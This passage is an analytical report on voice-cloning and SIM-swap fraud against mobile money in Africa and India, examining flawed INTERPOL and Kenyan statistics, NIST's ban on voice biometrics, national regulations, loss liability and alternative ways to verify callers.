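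There are still decent reasons to think such frauds are rare. A matching voice gets a caller through only part of the account recovery process, and only if the customer has enrolled. Fraudsters also have proven ways to get a victim's number without a recording of the victim. The lack of public cases is consistent with such frauds being rare for these reasons, but also with a small number going undetected.

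### INTERPOL's 55 per cent

INTERPOL's assessment is the most widely quoted source on how common AI-enabled fraud is in Africa. It is based partly on a survey of 49 member countries, 36 of which responded. The response rate was highest in West Africa, at 94 per cent, and lowest in East Africa, the home of M-PESA, at 56 per cent.

Mobile money fraud was the most widely reported scam, cited by 35 of the 36 responding countries (97 per cent). This shows that the fraud occurs in nearly all of these countries, but not how often. Each country gave one answer, so a country with a few hundred cases a year counted as much as one with a hundred thousand.

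The figure on AI is more misleading. INTERPOL wrote that 55 per cent of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI in some capacity, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". But a single case cannot involve AI occasionally. The survey's options were "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure", which are natural answers to a question about how often an agency comes across AI.

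The arithmetic fits this reading, since 17 of 36 countries is 47 per cent and three is 8 per cent. So the survey almost certainly found that 20 countries saw AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, and only three of them saw it frequently. By August, INTERPOL (2026) was making an even stronger claim in a press release, that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa".

Suppose that every country handled the same number of cases, and that AI played a part in one case in 20 where agencies saw it occasionally, half of cases where they saw it frequently, and none in the other 16 countries. AI would then have played a part in about 6.5 per cent of all cases, far below 55 per cent. These rates are invented, and we can't tell from the survey whether the true share is higher or lower.

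Even a correct figure for AI would be of little use for estimating how common voice cloning is, because the assessment also uses the term for machine-written phishing messages, fake sexual images, false identity documents and malicious software. It mentions voice clones in a list of things that scammers generate, and in a sentence about criminals who use false audio and video to impersonate officials, executives and relatives, but INTERPOL gives no count of them.

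Many respondents were also poorly placed to know. In the same survey, only 22 per cent of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and 94 per cent of agencies said they lacked sufficient forensic tools. An officer's answer of "occasionally" is therefore an impression, which may be too high because AI is in the news, or too low because an untrained officer would not notice a good clone.

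### Kenya's 327 per cent and 123,000 SIM cards

INTERPOL made a similar mistake with its figures for Kenya. It wrote that SIM swap fraud rose by 327 per cent in 2025, and that criminals obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and stole an estimated $3.8 million from customers' accounts. Its only source was a story by Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster.

allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025) carries that story. It reports that Safaricom's investigations into SIM swap fraud rose from 11 to 47, which is indeed an increase of 327 per cent. The story does not mention 123,000 SIM cards or $3.8 million.

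The investigations are also a poor measure of fraud against customers, because most of them seem to target Safaricom's own staff. Ngugi (2022), in *Safaricom fires 24 employees for M-Pesa fraud*, reported that the company carried out 27 fraud investigations in the year to March 2022, dismissed 24 employees and warned three others, so every investigation ended in action against an employee. Ten of the investigations concerned SIM swaps, up from four the year before.

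Safaricom's own estimate of SIM swap fraud is much larger than its count of investigations. *Safaricom cuts SIM swap fraud to 40 in every 750,000 swaps* (Lawi, 2024) reported that the company handled about 28,000 SIM swaps a day, of which 40 in every 750,000 were malicious. That would be about 1.5 fraudulent swaps a day, or some 545 a year, while the corresponding count of investigations was 11. The rise in investigations from 11 to 47 could mean that more staff were helping fraudsters, or that Safaricom was looking harder at cases it already had.

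The increase could also reflect a change in how Safaricom sorts its cases. SIM swap investigations rose 327 per cent, from 11 to 47, while investigations into policy breaches involving unauthorised access fell from 92 to 57. The combined total barely changed, from 103 to 104, which is consistent with a change in sorting but doesn't prove it.

The 123,000 SIM cards most likely come from a different fraud in a different year. Citizen Digital's *Revealed* reported the arrest of eight people suspected of defrauding Fuliza, the overdraft service attached to M-PESA, of more than 500 million shillings. Police said that over 123,000 new phone numbers joined Fuliza and took loans in January 2022, that their holders vanished without repaying, and that the group had registered the SIM cards with false identity numbers. Connecting Africa's *Safaricom falls victim to $4M SIM card fraud* put the loss at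 $4 million, close to INTERPOL's figure of $3.8 million.

If that is the origin, the fraud used new SIM cards, with no swapping, and took the lender's money instead of draining customers' accounts. With 500 million shillings spread over 123,000 phone numbers, each would have owed about 4,000 shillings, a believable amount for a small overdraft. There may be another source in which Safaricom found exactly the same number of fraudulent cards in 2025, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

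The mistake has since spread to The Standard's *Alarm as more Kenyans fall victim to online scam, mobile money fraud*, which credits INTERPOL with finding that Kenya detected 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025, "a 327 per cent increase". The article combines the number from one story with the growth rate from another.

Kenyan phone fraud may well have grown sharply all the same. The Standard also cites Central Bank of Kenya estimates that customers lost about 811 million shillings through mobile banking in 2024, up from 182 million the year before, a 344 per cent rise in the money lost. Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack* cites Safaricom's annual report for an 87 per cent rise in cases of mobile banking fraud, driven by social engineering, stolen credentials and SIM swaps. Mobile banking means bank accounts that customers use through a phone, so these are not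 M-PESA losses, and neither source attributes any of them to cloned voices.

### Frauds that need no clone

A SIM swap can let thieves take mobile money without a cloned voice. In June 2026, Kenyan detectives arrested a man suspected of using one to take 450,500 shillings from a woman's M-PESA account. *DCI arrests SIM-swap fraud suspect in Sh450k M-Pesa theft probe* (Kipkemoi, 2026) reported that the victim had moved to the United States for work in 2019, and that officers found two phones and six SIM card holders at the suspect's home. Nobody has suggested that he imitated her voice. The sum was several times larger than any loss in the Indian cases, even after currency conversion.

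Dishonest employees also enable fraud. Waweru (2025), in *Safaricom Sacks 113 Employees in Crackdown on Fraudulent Practices*, reported that dismissals at Safaricom had risen from 95 to 113 in a year and that several of the cases involved SIM swaps. Wakoba counted 118 dismissals at the company in the year to March 2026, compared with 24 in the year to March 2022. Among banks, TechCabal listed 34 dismissals for fraud and negligence at KCB Group in 2024, and more than 1,200 at Equity Group in May 2025.

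Dismissals rise when a company catches more people, so they don't measure how much fraud employees commit. In 2024 Safaricom introduced automated systems to flag risky SIM swaps and suspicious access to accounts, which are likely to expose more cases. But the dismissals do show that fraudsters can get inside help on a meaningful scale. A corrupt employee can replace a SIM without the persuasion that an impostor with a cloned voice would need.

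Fewer public figures are available elsewhere. In its discussion of mobile money fraud, INTERPOL wrote that Ghanaians lost $1.3 million in the first quarter of 2025, and that Tanzania recorded 19 per cent fewer attempts after it enforced SIM registration more strictly. If stricter registration caused the fall in Tanzania, much of that fraud depended on SIM cards in false names, which fraudsters need whether or not they clone voices.

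Fraudsters already have a range of established methods, which suggests that cloning accounts for a small share of mobile money fraud at present. Cloning adds most to frauds in which the caller pretends to be a friend or relative, and the impostors in Congo who asked a victim's friends for rent money were already attempting these without it. A clone can therefore make an existing fraud more convincing, or extend it to people who would have insisted on a call, without being recorded in statistics as a new type of crime.

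### Statistics from companies that sell protection

Companies that sell identity checks publish many of the most striking figures on deepfakes. INTERPOL's assessment cites a report by one such company, Smile ID, that deepfake incidents across Africa rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. INTERPOL gives neither the starting number nor a definition of an incident, so the rise could be from ten cases to 70.

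A vendor will also flag more fakes if it signs up more clients or improves its software, even if criminals do nothing new. If the company published how many checks it ran and how many it flagged each quarter, others could work out a rate, which would partly correct for this. Without those numbers, the sevenfold rise can't be used to estimate how many people in Africa received a call from a cloned voice.

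Individual stories can mislead in the same way. VOA Zimbabwe reported that someone had sent money from a Kenyan man's account without his permission and taken out a loan that he spent months repaying. Safaricom told him that its records showed his fingerprint on the withdrawal. The article presents him as a victim of biometric fraud, which it defines as copying a person's characteristics, "like their voice or fingerprints".

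Yet the article also mentions that the authorities later recovered his phone, so the thief evidently had the phone itself. That is a simpler explanation than a copied fingerprint, and it does not involve a copied voice. This case is therefore not evidence that criminals were cloning Kenyans' biometrics.

### Unreported frauds and unproven clones

Many frauds go unreported, which makes voice cloning look rarer than it is. It can also look more common than it is because victims, police and journalists label calls as cloned without proof.

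Under-reporting is certainly large. INTERPOL put reported cybercrime losses in Africa at $484 million for 87,000 victims in 2025, and estimated the actual damage at $5 billion or more, about ten times as much. The reported losses average about $5,600 a victim, more than most mobile money customers hold. People who lose the equivalent of $30 are probably almost absent from these figures, since they have little reason to report a loss when reporting rarely gets the money back. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, for example, the authorities returned 0.18 per cent of what victims lost between 2021 and 2025.

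Investigators also struggle to get evidence in the cases that victims do report. INTERPOL noted that operators often refuse to hand over SIM swap records without a court order, which can take weeks. By then, a fraudster has had time to move the money and discard the SIM card.

The share of cases mistakenly labelled as voice cloning is harder to measure, because nobody has rechecked a set of supposed cases. None of the few detailed Indian reports includes published forensic proof, so the share could be anywhere from none to most. Under-reporting probably distorts the count more. Even if half of the calls that victims describe as cloned were ordinary imitation, the number of genuine clones could still be many times the number that newspapers report.

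The number of voice-cloning frauds in India is very uncertain because, as Seth notes, the government doesn't count them separately. If clones featured in one in a thousand of the 2.8 million complaints in 2025, there would have been about 2,800 cases, or nearly eight a day, but at one in a hundred thousand there would have been only 28. Newspapers could easily have run the same few stories either way, because editors choose such cases for their novelty.

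India could narrow this range cheaply by adding a question to the complaint form of its national system for reporting financial cyber fraud, asking whether the caller sounded like somebody the victim knows. The answers would give a ceiling for the number of reported frauds in which a clone could have impersonated a friend or relative, though they would not prove that any voice was cloned. If that number rose quickly while other phone frauds did not, it would be the first good evidence that cheap cloning was changing what criminals do. Operators in Africa could ask the same question when customers call to report that they have sent money to a fraudster.

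## What do standards and regulators now require?

The strictest rule on voice matching is a US government standard that has barred it for logging in to federal services since July 2025, but the standard does not bind mobile money operators. Regulators of phone-based payments in Africa and Asia have mostly written rules about SIM cards, one-time codes and transfers. Ghana's central bank still lists voice identification as one way a call centre may check a customer's identity.

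### The American ban on voice matching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines on how online services should establish who is using them. It released the fourth revision in July 2025. The volume on logging in, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), covers voice in one sentence: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." In NIST's usage, the capitalised "SHALL NOT" marks a prohibition rather than a recommendation. The previous edition, published in June 2017, six months before Safaricom launched Jitambulishe, had no such ban.

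Temoshok and colleagues give no reason for that sentence, but they explain why they give biometrics in general only a limited role. The false acceptance rate, the usual measure of accuracy, "does not account for active impersonation attacks". A biometric characteristic is not a secret, because other people can often obtain it online or without consent. Biometric matching is also probabilistic, whereas a PIN is either right or wrong.

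The numbers in the guidelines help to explain why voice fared worst. A permitted biometric system must wrongly match no more than one ordinary impostor in 10,000. At that setting, Hong and colleagues saw 43 to 83 per cent of their clones accepted. Temoshok and colleagues also recommend that attacks with fakes succeed less than 7 per cent of the time in testing. The rates Hong and colleagues found were six to twelve times that limit, though their test was different because they fed the clones to the software as digital files.

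A phone call would fail other requirements even without the ban. An organisation that compares biometrics centrally must authenticate the sensor, or the device that contains it, before receiving the sample over a protected channel. A mobile operator can authenticate the SIM in a handset but cannot tell whether the sound on the line came from a person speaking into the microphone.

NIST's ban on voice biometrics applies even when the voice is one of two proofs of identity. The guidelines allow other biometrics, but only in combination with a physical device that the customer holds. Vodacom Tanzania's SautiPass, which the company describes as part of a two-step process, would therefore not meet the standard, and neither would Jitambulishe, even when the customer calls from the registered SIM. The ban does not cover call-centre staff who recognise a caller's voice, because the guidelines define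 biometrics as automated recognition.

Suppliers of voice verification could reasonably object that NIST has banned a whole method because of its weakest form. Farhadipour and colleagues combined speaker verification with a clone detector and got an equal error rate of 2.08 per cent against ordinary impostors and clones together, which suggests that a well-defended voice check could get under 7 per cent in a laboratory. NIST requires fake detection for faces and recommends it for fingerprints and irises, so it could have set a similar condition for voices. The case for a ban is that voice systems would struggle to keep meeting that condition. Hong and colleagues' detector had an error rate below 1 per cent on familiar generators but about 25 per cent on new ones, so an agency that passed the test one year would have no assurance of passing it the next.

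The NIST guidelines bind US federal agencies, except for national security systems, and others may adopt them voluntarily. They still matter to operators elsewhere, because an operator that now relies on a voice to replace a SIM would have to explain to a court or regulator why it accepted a method that NIST had ruled out. An operator that introduced voice verification in 2017 could point out that the guidelines did not forbid it at the time.

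### Codes sent over the phone network

NIST allows an automated call to read a one-time code to a customer, but does not allow a system to identify the customer by voice. It does restrict codes sent by text message or phone call, which travel over the public switched telephone network (PSTN): "Use of the PSTN for out-of-band verification is restricted". Out-of-band means that the code arrives by a different route from the login itself. NIST put no other method in the restricted category.

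An organisation that keeps using a restricted method has to assess and accept the risk, and acknowledge that it will probably grow. It must also:

- offer customers at least one alternative that is not restricted
- tell them about the risk in terms they can understand
- plan how it would manage if NIST withdrew permission.

NIST recommends looking for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code. This is easier for a mobile money operator than for a bank, because the operator makes the SIM change itself, while the bank has to ask the operator about it.

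These conditions address theft of the phone number but not deception of its owner. Temoshok and colleagues state that a code the customer types in does not resist phishing, since an impostor who obtains it can pass it on to the real service. Callers exploit this weakness when they persuade a customer to read out a code, whether or not they use a cloned voice.

NIST is stricter about email than about text messages and forbids using it to deliver login codes. It does allow emailed confirmation codes for checking an address or recovering an account, neither of which it counts as logging in.

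### Suppliers that have stopped offering voice verification

The clearest withdrawal is Amazon Connect Voice ID, which verified callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service. Amazon launched it in 2021, closed it to new customers on 20 May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. Amazon's AWS documentation, *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, warned that after that date customers would lose access to the feature and everything stored in it.

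AWS announced in its newsletter for call-centre customers that it would end support for voice biometrics. *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (Biometric Update, 2025) reported that Amazon directed customers to another supplier in the same field. Amazon would be unlikely to do that if it had lost faith in voice checks, even though the University of Waterloo's attack had succeeded against Amazon Connect in 2023. Simon Marchand, a fraud and biometrics consultant, told the site that Amazon "didn't know what it was doing with voice biometrics", which blames the company's handling of the product rather than the technology.

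Microsoft may have made a similar decision. ValidSoft, which sells voice verification, mentioned in passing on its blog recent announcements that Microsoft was ending its Nuance Gatekeeper voice products. This is weak evidence about Microsoft's motives, because ValidSoft could gain those customers and gave no date or reason.

Institutions that use voice checks have changed more slowly than these suppliers. The Australian Taxation Office still covered voiceprints in its privacy notice of January 2026, nearly three years after a journalist used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Centrelink, the benefits service.

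A supplier's withdrawal can create a security problem. Voiceprints from different software are generally not comparable, because each neural network produces its own kind of numerical summary of a voice. Safaricom said in 2017 that it kept voiceprints but no recordings. If an operator in that position changed supplier, it would probably have to ask millions of customers to enrol again. It would first have to identify each of them by some other means, and if it can do that reliably, it has less need for voice authentication.

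### Kenya

Kenya's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* took effect on 4 November 2025. It extended the offence of phishing, which had covered websites and messages, to anyone who "makes a call" with the same intent. It also added a definition of identity theft that lists a person's SIM card alongside their name, identity number, bank card and password.

The Act as gazetted does not create a separate offence of SIM swapping, although many Kenyans believe it does because news outlets reported one. allAfrica's *Explained*, for example, describes a new section 42A under which anyone who transfers SIM card data without the owner's consent faces criminal penalties. That section was in the Bill, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *What is in the Computer Misuse and Cybercrime (Amendment) Bill, 2024*, but is not in the Act. *Investigation And Prosecution Of Offences Under The Computer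 Misuse And Cybercrimes Act* (2026), a September guide for police and prosecutors from the Office of the Director of Public Prosecutions, does not list a separate SIM-swap offence either.

Kenya lost little by dropping the section, since its maximum prison term was shorter than that for identity theft.

| Offence | Maximum fine (shillings) | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised SIM swap (in the Bill, not enacted) | 200,000 | 2 years |
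| Identity theft and impersonation | 200,000 | 3 years |
| Phishing, now including calls | 300,000 | 3 years |
| Computer fraud that yields an economic benefit | 20 million | 10 years |

A court can impose both a fine and a prison term for any of these offences. Detectives suspect a man of taking 450,500 shillings from one woman's M-PESA account in June 2026. The fine for identity theft is less than half that amount, so prosecutors in such cases have good reason to add a charge of computer fraud.

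The phishing offence fits some voice frauds better than others. It covers a caller who poses as Safaricom staff to get a PIN, because that caller is trying to make the customer disclose personal information. It does not obviously cover a caller who imitates a cousin and asks for money for an operation, because that caller may never ask for any information. Prosecutors could turn to computer fraud, which includes gaining an economic benefit dishonestly through the use of any data or program, such as cloning software. But the Office of the Director of Public Prosecutions advises that the evidence should show that the suspect "intentionally input false data or manipulated a system process", and deceiving a relative involves neither. Kenya's ordinary law against obtaining property by false pretences would still apply.

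It is also unclear whether using a cloned voice is identity theft. The offence covers dishonest use of another person's electronic signature, password "or any other unique identification feature", which could well include a voiceprint that unlocks an account. However, the list in the new definition does not include voices. The list may also have little practical effect, because the guide still describes the offence in terms of signatures, passwords and identification features, and does not mention SIM cards.

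Prosecutors don't have to prove that a voice was cloned, since none of these offences depends on how the caller produced it. This makes cases easier to bring, because the evidence about the voice will usually be poor. According to the guide, operators' call data records hold the numbers, times and duration of a call but none of the speech. Because prosecutors don't have to prove cloning, convictions will not show how many frauds used it.

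A court challenge left the provisions on calls and SIM cards in place. ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026), a joint statement with other groups that had challenged the law, reports that on 2 July 2026 the High Court struck down a government committee's power to block access to websites. The court also struck down an addition to the offence of cyber harassment that covered messages likely to drive a person to suicide. The prosecutors' guide, published two months later, treats the extension of phishing to calls as current law.

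The amendment applies only to offenders. It does not require operators to check who is asking for a replacement SIM, and it does not specify who bears the loss. A court can order a convicted offender to compensate the victim, but this helps only the few victims whose cases reach conviction and whose offenders still have the money.

### Ghana

Ghana has gone further than Kenya in regulating the companies themselves. The Bank of Ghana's *Cyber and Information Security Directive* (March 2026) applies to every institution the central bank licenses, including payment companies. News Ghana's *BoG Replaces Eight-Year-Old Cyber Rules With Sweeping New Directive* reports that it replaces rules from 2018 and covers institutions ranging from the largest commercial banks to mobile money operators. According to Ntow (2026), in *BoG heightens effort to safeguard Ghana's digital financial sector*, the earlier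 directive focused on universal banks. The requirements vary with an institution's size and risk, and the central bank can sanction those that fail to comply.

The Bank of Ghana's directive lets each institution choose its call-centre checks. The institution's head of information security must advise on how to authenticate a customer, given the transaction's risk and the available technologies, "such as numerical password, voice identification, among others". The Bank of Ghana named voice as an acceptable example eight months after NIST banned it. The directive refers institutions to NIST for handling security incidents, but not for identifying customers.

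Other parts of the same paragraph make voice checks harder to use. Customers must have authentication factors "exclusively dedicated to call centre use". People use their voices in every conversation, so it is hard to see how a voice could qualify. An automated phone line may give out only summary information that reveals nothing about the customer's identity, and the customer must log in with a username and password. Under this rule, an automated line could not issue a new M-PESA start key to a caller whose voice matched, which is how the GSMA described Jitambulishe working at its launch. The institution would have to involve a member of staff.

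The rules unusually let staff take account of a voice but bar machines from acting on one, even though people are poor at recognising clones of strangers. The rules do ensure that a person handles any request that could transfer control of an account. Whether that person does better than a machine depends on what else they check.

The directive's requirement to record calls may matter more for cloned voices than its rules on authentication. Institutions must record every call-centre conversation with a customer and the information on the staff member's screen, and keep encrypted copies for as long as the law requires. If a Ghanaian customer disputed a recovery, there should be audio for an examiner to study, but there might be none for a Kenyan customer whose operator kept only a voiceprint. The recordings would also be useful to anyone who wanted to clone customers' voices, and the Bank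 of Ghana classes them as sensitive and restricts access.

The rules on biometrics mainly address theft of the stored data. Institutions must encrypt the database and any data in transit, and allow only the authentication system to use the database. Like Safaricom's encryption, these precautions do not protect against an impostor who has recorded the customer's voice elsewhere.

The parts on artificial intelligence could protect against clones instead. Institutions that use machine learning in customer interaction or fraud detection must have each model independently validated and tested against deliberate attacks before they use it. They must also monitor it, be able to switch it off and report incidents in which somebody evades it. Speaker verification is a machine-learning model used in customer interaction, so on a natural reading an institution would have to test it against cloned voices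 and report any fraud in which a clone passed verification. The central bank could confirm that reading. Institutions must also test the security of their call centres at least once a year, and they could include cloned voices in those tests.

The Bank of Ghana requires customers to enter a one-time code or use biometrics before transferring money to another person. The code must be sent over a separate channel, such as text message or email. NIST allows codes to be sent by text message only under certain conditions, and it forbids sending them by email. A text message is hardly a separate channel for a mobile money customer, because it arrives on the SIM that the account depends on.

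The directive's password rules could make account recovery more frequent, because customers must change their passwords at least every 90 days and will forget them more often. An institution must block access after no more than five consecutive failed attempts. It may then unblock the password once it has identified the customer from identity records and account information, which is close to the method that Safaricom introduced voice verification to replace.

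### Nigeria, Tanzania, India and the Philippines

Nigeria and Tanzania have focused on who holds a SIM card. In December 2020, Nigerian authorities ordered operators to link SIM cards to customers' national identity numbers, and operators later barred unlinked numbers. Tanzania made customers re-register their SIM cards with a national identity number and fingerprints, and operators began cutting off unregistered numbers in January 2020.

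The Reserve Bank of India issued directions on authenticating digital payments in September 2025, which apply from April 2026. They require at least two proofs of identity for each payment, and for most remote payments at least one must be unique to that transaction. A code sent by text message still counts as a proof. A firm that ignores the directions must compensate the customer in full for any resulting loss. The Indian government also amended its IT Rules in February 2026 to require online platforms to label artificially generated audio, images and video. Those rules address fake clips on social media but do little about a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call, which no platform can label.

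The Philippines has focused more on what happens after a fraud. The Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act of July 2024 made it a crime to gain access to someone's account through social engineering. It also allows financial institutions to hold disputed funds for up to 30 days, and makes those without adequate controls liable to repay customers. In 2025 the central bank issued rules limiting the use of one-time codes that other people can intercept, such as those sent by text message or email.

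| Country | Rule | In effect from | What it changes for phone-based payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | NIST digital identity guidelines | July 2025 | Bans voice matching; restricts codes sent over the phone network. Binds federal agencies only |
| Kenya | Computer misuse amendment | November 2025 | Extends phishing to calls; adds SIM cards to the definition of identity theft |
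| Ghana | Cyber and information security directive | March 2026 | Allows voice identification in call centres; limits automated lines; requires codes or biometrics for transfers |
| Nigeria | Linking of SIM cards to identity numbers | December 2020 | Ties each number to an identified person |
| Tanzania | Biometric SIM registration | January 2020 (cut-off of unregistered numbers) | Ties each number to an identity record and fingerprints |
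| India | Reserve Bank authentication directions | April 2026 | Requires two proofs; makes firms pay for losses caused by non-compliance |
| India | IT Rules amendments | February 2026 | Requires labels on synthetic audio online |
| Philippines | Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act and central bank rules | July 2024 and 2025 | Allows holds on disputed funds; makes firms with poor controls liable; limits interceptable codes |

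Regulators revise such rules often, so the dates in the table show when each rule began and not every change since.

### Why most rules act on the SIM card and the payment

Only three of the eight rules in the table deal directly with voices or synthetic audio. NIST forbids voice matching, Ghana permits it, and India's IT Rules require labels on synthetic recordings. The Indian rules are the only ones aimed mainly at synthetic media, and they hardly apply to phone calls. The other five cover the SIM card, the code or the transfer.

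Restricting what a new SIM can do is a reasonable choice, given how the known frauds work. Thieves may obtain a replacement SIM through a dishonest employee, an impostor in a shop or a cloned voice, and the restriction protects against all three. A rule about cloned voices would help only with the last. It would also need regular revision as the software changed, unlike a delay on large transfers.

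But these rules leave a gap at SIM replacement, where a voice matters most. Registration establishes who owns a number, but it does not ensure that the person asking for a replacement SIM is that owner unless the operator repeats the fingerprint check. The Democratic Republic of Congo addresses this by requiring fingerprints and photographs at SIM replacement. In a country without such a requirement, an operator could register every customer correctly and still give a number to a caller who sounds like its owner.

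Responsibility for that gap is often divided between a central bank, which supervises the account, and a telecoms regulator, which usually supervises the SIM card. A fraudulent recovery involves both the account and the SIM card. Ghana's directive binds the institutions that the Bank of Ghana licenses, so it may cover a mobile money company's call centre but not the counter where the phone company replaces SIM cards. The simplest remedy would be a joint rule on the proof required before a replacement SIM gives access to money.

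### Did SIM registration reduce fraud in Tanzania?

INTERPOL reported that Tanzania recorded 19 per cent fewer mobile money fraud attempts after it enforced SIM registration more strictly. This is the only published figure that connects any of these rules with a change in fraud. Stricter registration is a plausible cause, because fraudsters call victims and receive money on numbers registered in false names, and it makes those numbers harder to replace when operators block them.

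The fall may have other explanations. The figures include only attempts that someone noticed, so they would also fall if customers stopped reporting calls or operators changed what they counted. Fraudsters may have switched to methods the figures don't capture, such as persuading customers in person or working with employees. Tanzania had already required fingerprints for several years, so if that requirement caused the fall, it would have to be through stricter enforcement. Operators may also have introduced other controls or warned customers at the same time. There was no comparison country or region to show what would have happened anyway.

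The number of attempts is also a poor guide to harm. Suppose attempts fell from 1,000 to 810, but the share that succeeded rose from 10 to 12.5 per cent because only the more skilled fraudsters continued. The number of victims would go from 100 to about 101. The success rates are invented, but they show why a regulator would want figures for money lost as well as attempts.

Publishing Tanzania's figures by type of fraud could help show whether registration reduced fraud. If it did, frauds that depend on numbers in false names should have fallen sharply, and frauds by employees hardly at all. Registration probably would not stop a caller with a cloned voice who used a legitimately registered phone or a stolen one.

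### Who should bear the loss?

Disputes over losses depend on whether the customer approved the payment. If an impostor recovers an account and empties it, the customer did nothing, and the operator chose the check that failed. This is a strong case for making the operator pay, and it is stronger if the check was a voice match, which the customer had no way of protecting. NIST makes a similar point about codes sent by phone: customers may have little understanding of the risks an organisation accepts for them and little ability to control those risks.

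Liability is much harder to decide when the customer was deceived into sending the money, as in the Indian cases in which a caller sounded like a relative. Banks and operators argue that they carried out a genuine instruction from the account holder. If they had to refund these payments, customers would have less reason to be careful, and some would invent frauds and split the money with the recipient. Operators would recover the cost through higher fees, which would fall most heavily on people who make many small payments. They might also refuse to serve customers who seem likely to be victims.

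Supporters of refunds answer that companies are better placed than customers to prevent these frauds. An operator can see that a number has received money from ten strangers in an afternoon, and it can delay a payment or freeze the recipient's account. It has little financial reason to do so if the customer always bears the loss. Better cloning strengthens this argument, because customers used to be able to protect themselves by ringing back and listening, and it is hard to call someone careless for believing a voice that software can hardly tell from the real one.

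Britain has gone furthest in making payment firms refund victims of fraud. Since October 2024, its firms have had to refund most customers who were deceived into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's firms splitting the cost equally. Sharing the cost gives the recipient's firm a reason to find out who is opening accounts to collect stolen money. India and the Philippines have a narrower rule, under which the firm pays if it failed to meet its own obligations, so a customer who was deceived despite every required check would generally not be refunded.

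The cost of refunds on mobile money would depend on the share of payments that result from deception, which nobody publishes. M-PESA processed 41.7 trillion shillings in the year to March 2026. If one shilling in every 10,000 went to fraudsters that way, full refunds would cost 4.17 billion shillings, or about 100 shillings per active customer and 0.09 shillings per transaction. If the rate were ten times higher, the cost would be too, and customers would notice it in their fees.

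A workable compromise for mobile money would make the operator pay in full for any loss that follows a fraudulent account recovery. When customers are tricked into making a payment, they would share the loss with the operators at each end, up to a modest limit. Most customers hold small balances, so a low limit would still cover nearly all of their losses while making false claims less profitable. The compromise would also give operators a direct reason to stop replacing SIM cards based on a voice, without requiring regulators to judge which voice software is good enough.

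## What can confirm a customer's identity instead of a voice?

A customer with a basic phone who calls the operator to recover an account may have lost the SIM, forgotten the PIN, or both. The replacement for a voice check has to work with what the customer still has. If the customer has the SIM, the network can confirm it without the customer doing anything. If the SIM is gone, the strongest substitute is an in-person visit, which can take a day's travel and depends on honest staff.

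### A PIN prompt on the handset

During a call, the operator can send a USSD menu to the registered phone. The customer types the PIN into it, and call-centre staff see only whether the PIN was right. A correct PIN shows that the caller has both the SIM and the PIN, so a cloned voice doesn't help an impostor who lacks either. Safaricom has been able to do this since at least 2018, when customers enrolling in Jitambulishe, its voice check, entered their PINs through a prompt on their handsets.

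African Bank, in South Africa, has the closest documented deployment. Its automated phone system recognised callers' numbers, but people often called from landlines or unregistered phones, and some did not have their PINs to hand. Staff then asked security questions, and verification added up to two minutes to a call. According to Entersekt's *African Bank chooses GSM authentication to simplify call center verification*, an undated account by the supplier, the bank now sends a USSD message to the customer's registered number at the start of the call, and the customer answers from the menu. Five months after the change, the bank was saving 250 staff hours a month, equivalent to 7,500 calls if each became two minutes shorter.

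Entersekt gives no fraud figures, and it describes a reply to a message without mentioning a PIN. A reply alone shows only that somebody holding the registered phone agreed, though this still excludes callers who know the customer's details but don't have the phone.

The prompt is a poor fit for account recovery, because a customer who has forgotten the PIN cannot type it and one who has lost the SIM never receives the menu. It suits calls about a mistaken transfer or a change of details, where the customer still has both the PIN and the SIM. Using it instead of security questions for those calls would leave staff more time for the difficult ones.

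A PIN prompt does not stop a caller from talking the real customer into approving something. The operator can reduce this risk by stating in the prompt exactly what the PIN will authorise, and by sending prompts only when the customer made the call. But operators work hard to teach customers to distrust any caller who wants a PIN, and a genuine prompt during a call weakens that lesson. Customers who cannot read the screen need a recorded voice to read the prompt aloud.

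### A silent check of the SIM

Each SIM holds an identity number and a secret key, which the network uses to authenticate it. When a customer calls the operator from their own phone, the operator can identify the SIM making the call and compare it with the one on the account. This check works on any handset and requires nothing from the customer. The SIM's identity is much better evidence than the number on a staff member's screen, because callers can fake that number.

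A bank cannot see any of this information, so mobile operators have begun to sell checks based on it. Through the GSMA's Open Gateway programme, operators offer common interfaces, written by the open-source project CAMARA, so that a company can send the same request to many networks. One interface, Number Verification, confirms that a customer is using the phone number they claim. Deutsche Telekom's *Number Verification* explains that it works through a smartphone's data connection, so it does not suit a bank whose customer is calling from a basic phone. GSMA's *The Dawn of a New Era for Authentication* still treats text messages as the fallback for people without smartphones.

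These interfaces have reached Africa slowly. GSMA's *Open Gateway* (2026) counted 64 commercial launches of Number Verification worldwide, including 21 in Europe and five in Africa. A mobile money operator does not need the interface to check its own customers, because it already runs the network.

The check proves where a call comes from but not who is speaking. It stops an impostor who calls from another phone, but not a thief with the handset, a relative who borrowed it, or somebody who has already obtained a replacement SIM. ITU's *Digital financial services security recommendations*, a non-binding report from May 2026, advises companies not to treat the SIM's identity alone as proof of a legitimate user, partly because the result is only as trustworthy as the network messages behind it. When a customer has forgotten the PIN, the silent check can supply only one of the two proofs the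 operator needs.

### A recent-swap check and a hold

An operator or bank can also look up when a customer's SIM last changed and limit payments for a while afterwards. In March 2023, Safaricom (2023) announced that six banks had signed up to a service that provides this information. Lawi (2023), in *Safaricom partners with banks to curb Sim swap, ATM fraud*, reported that the service would restrict withdrawals, but Safaricom promised only the information. Each bank judges how risky a transaction is and decides what to do about it, including whether to hold it.

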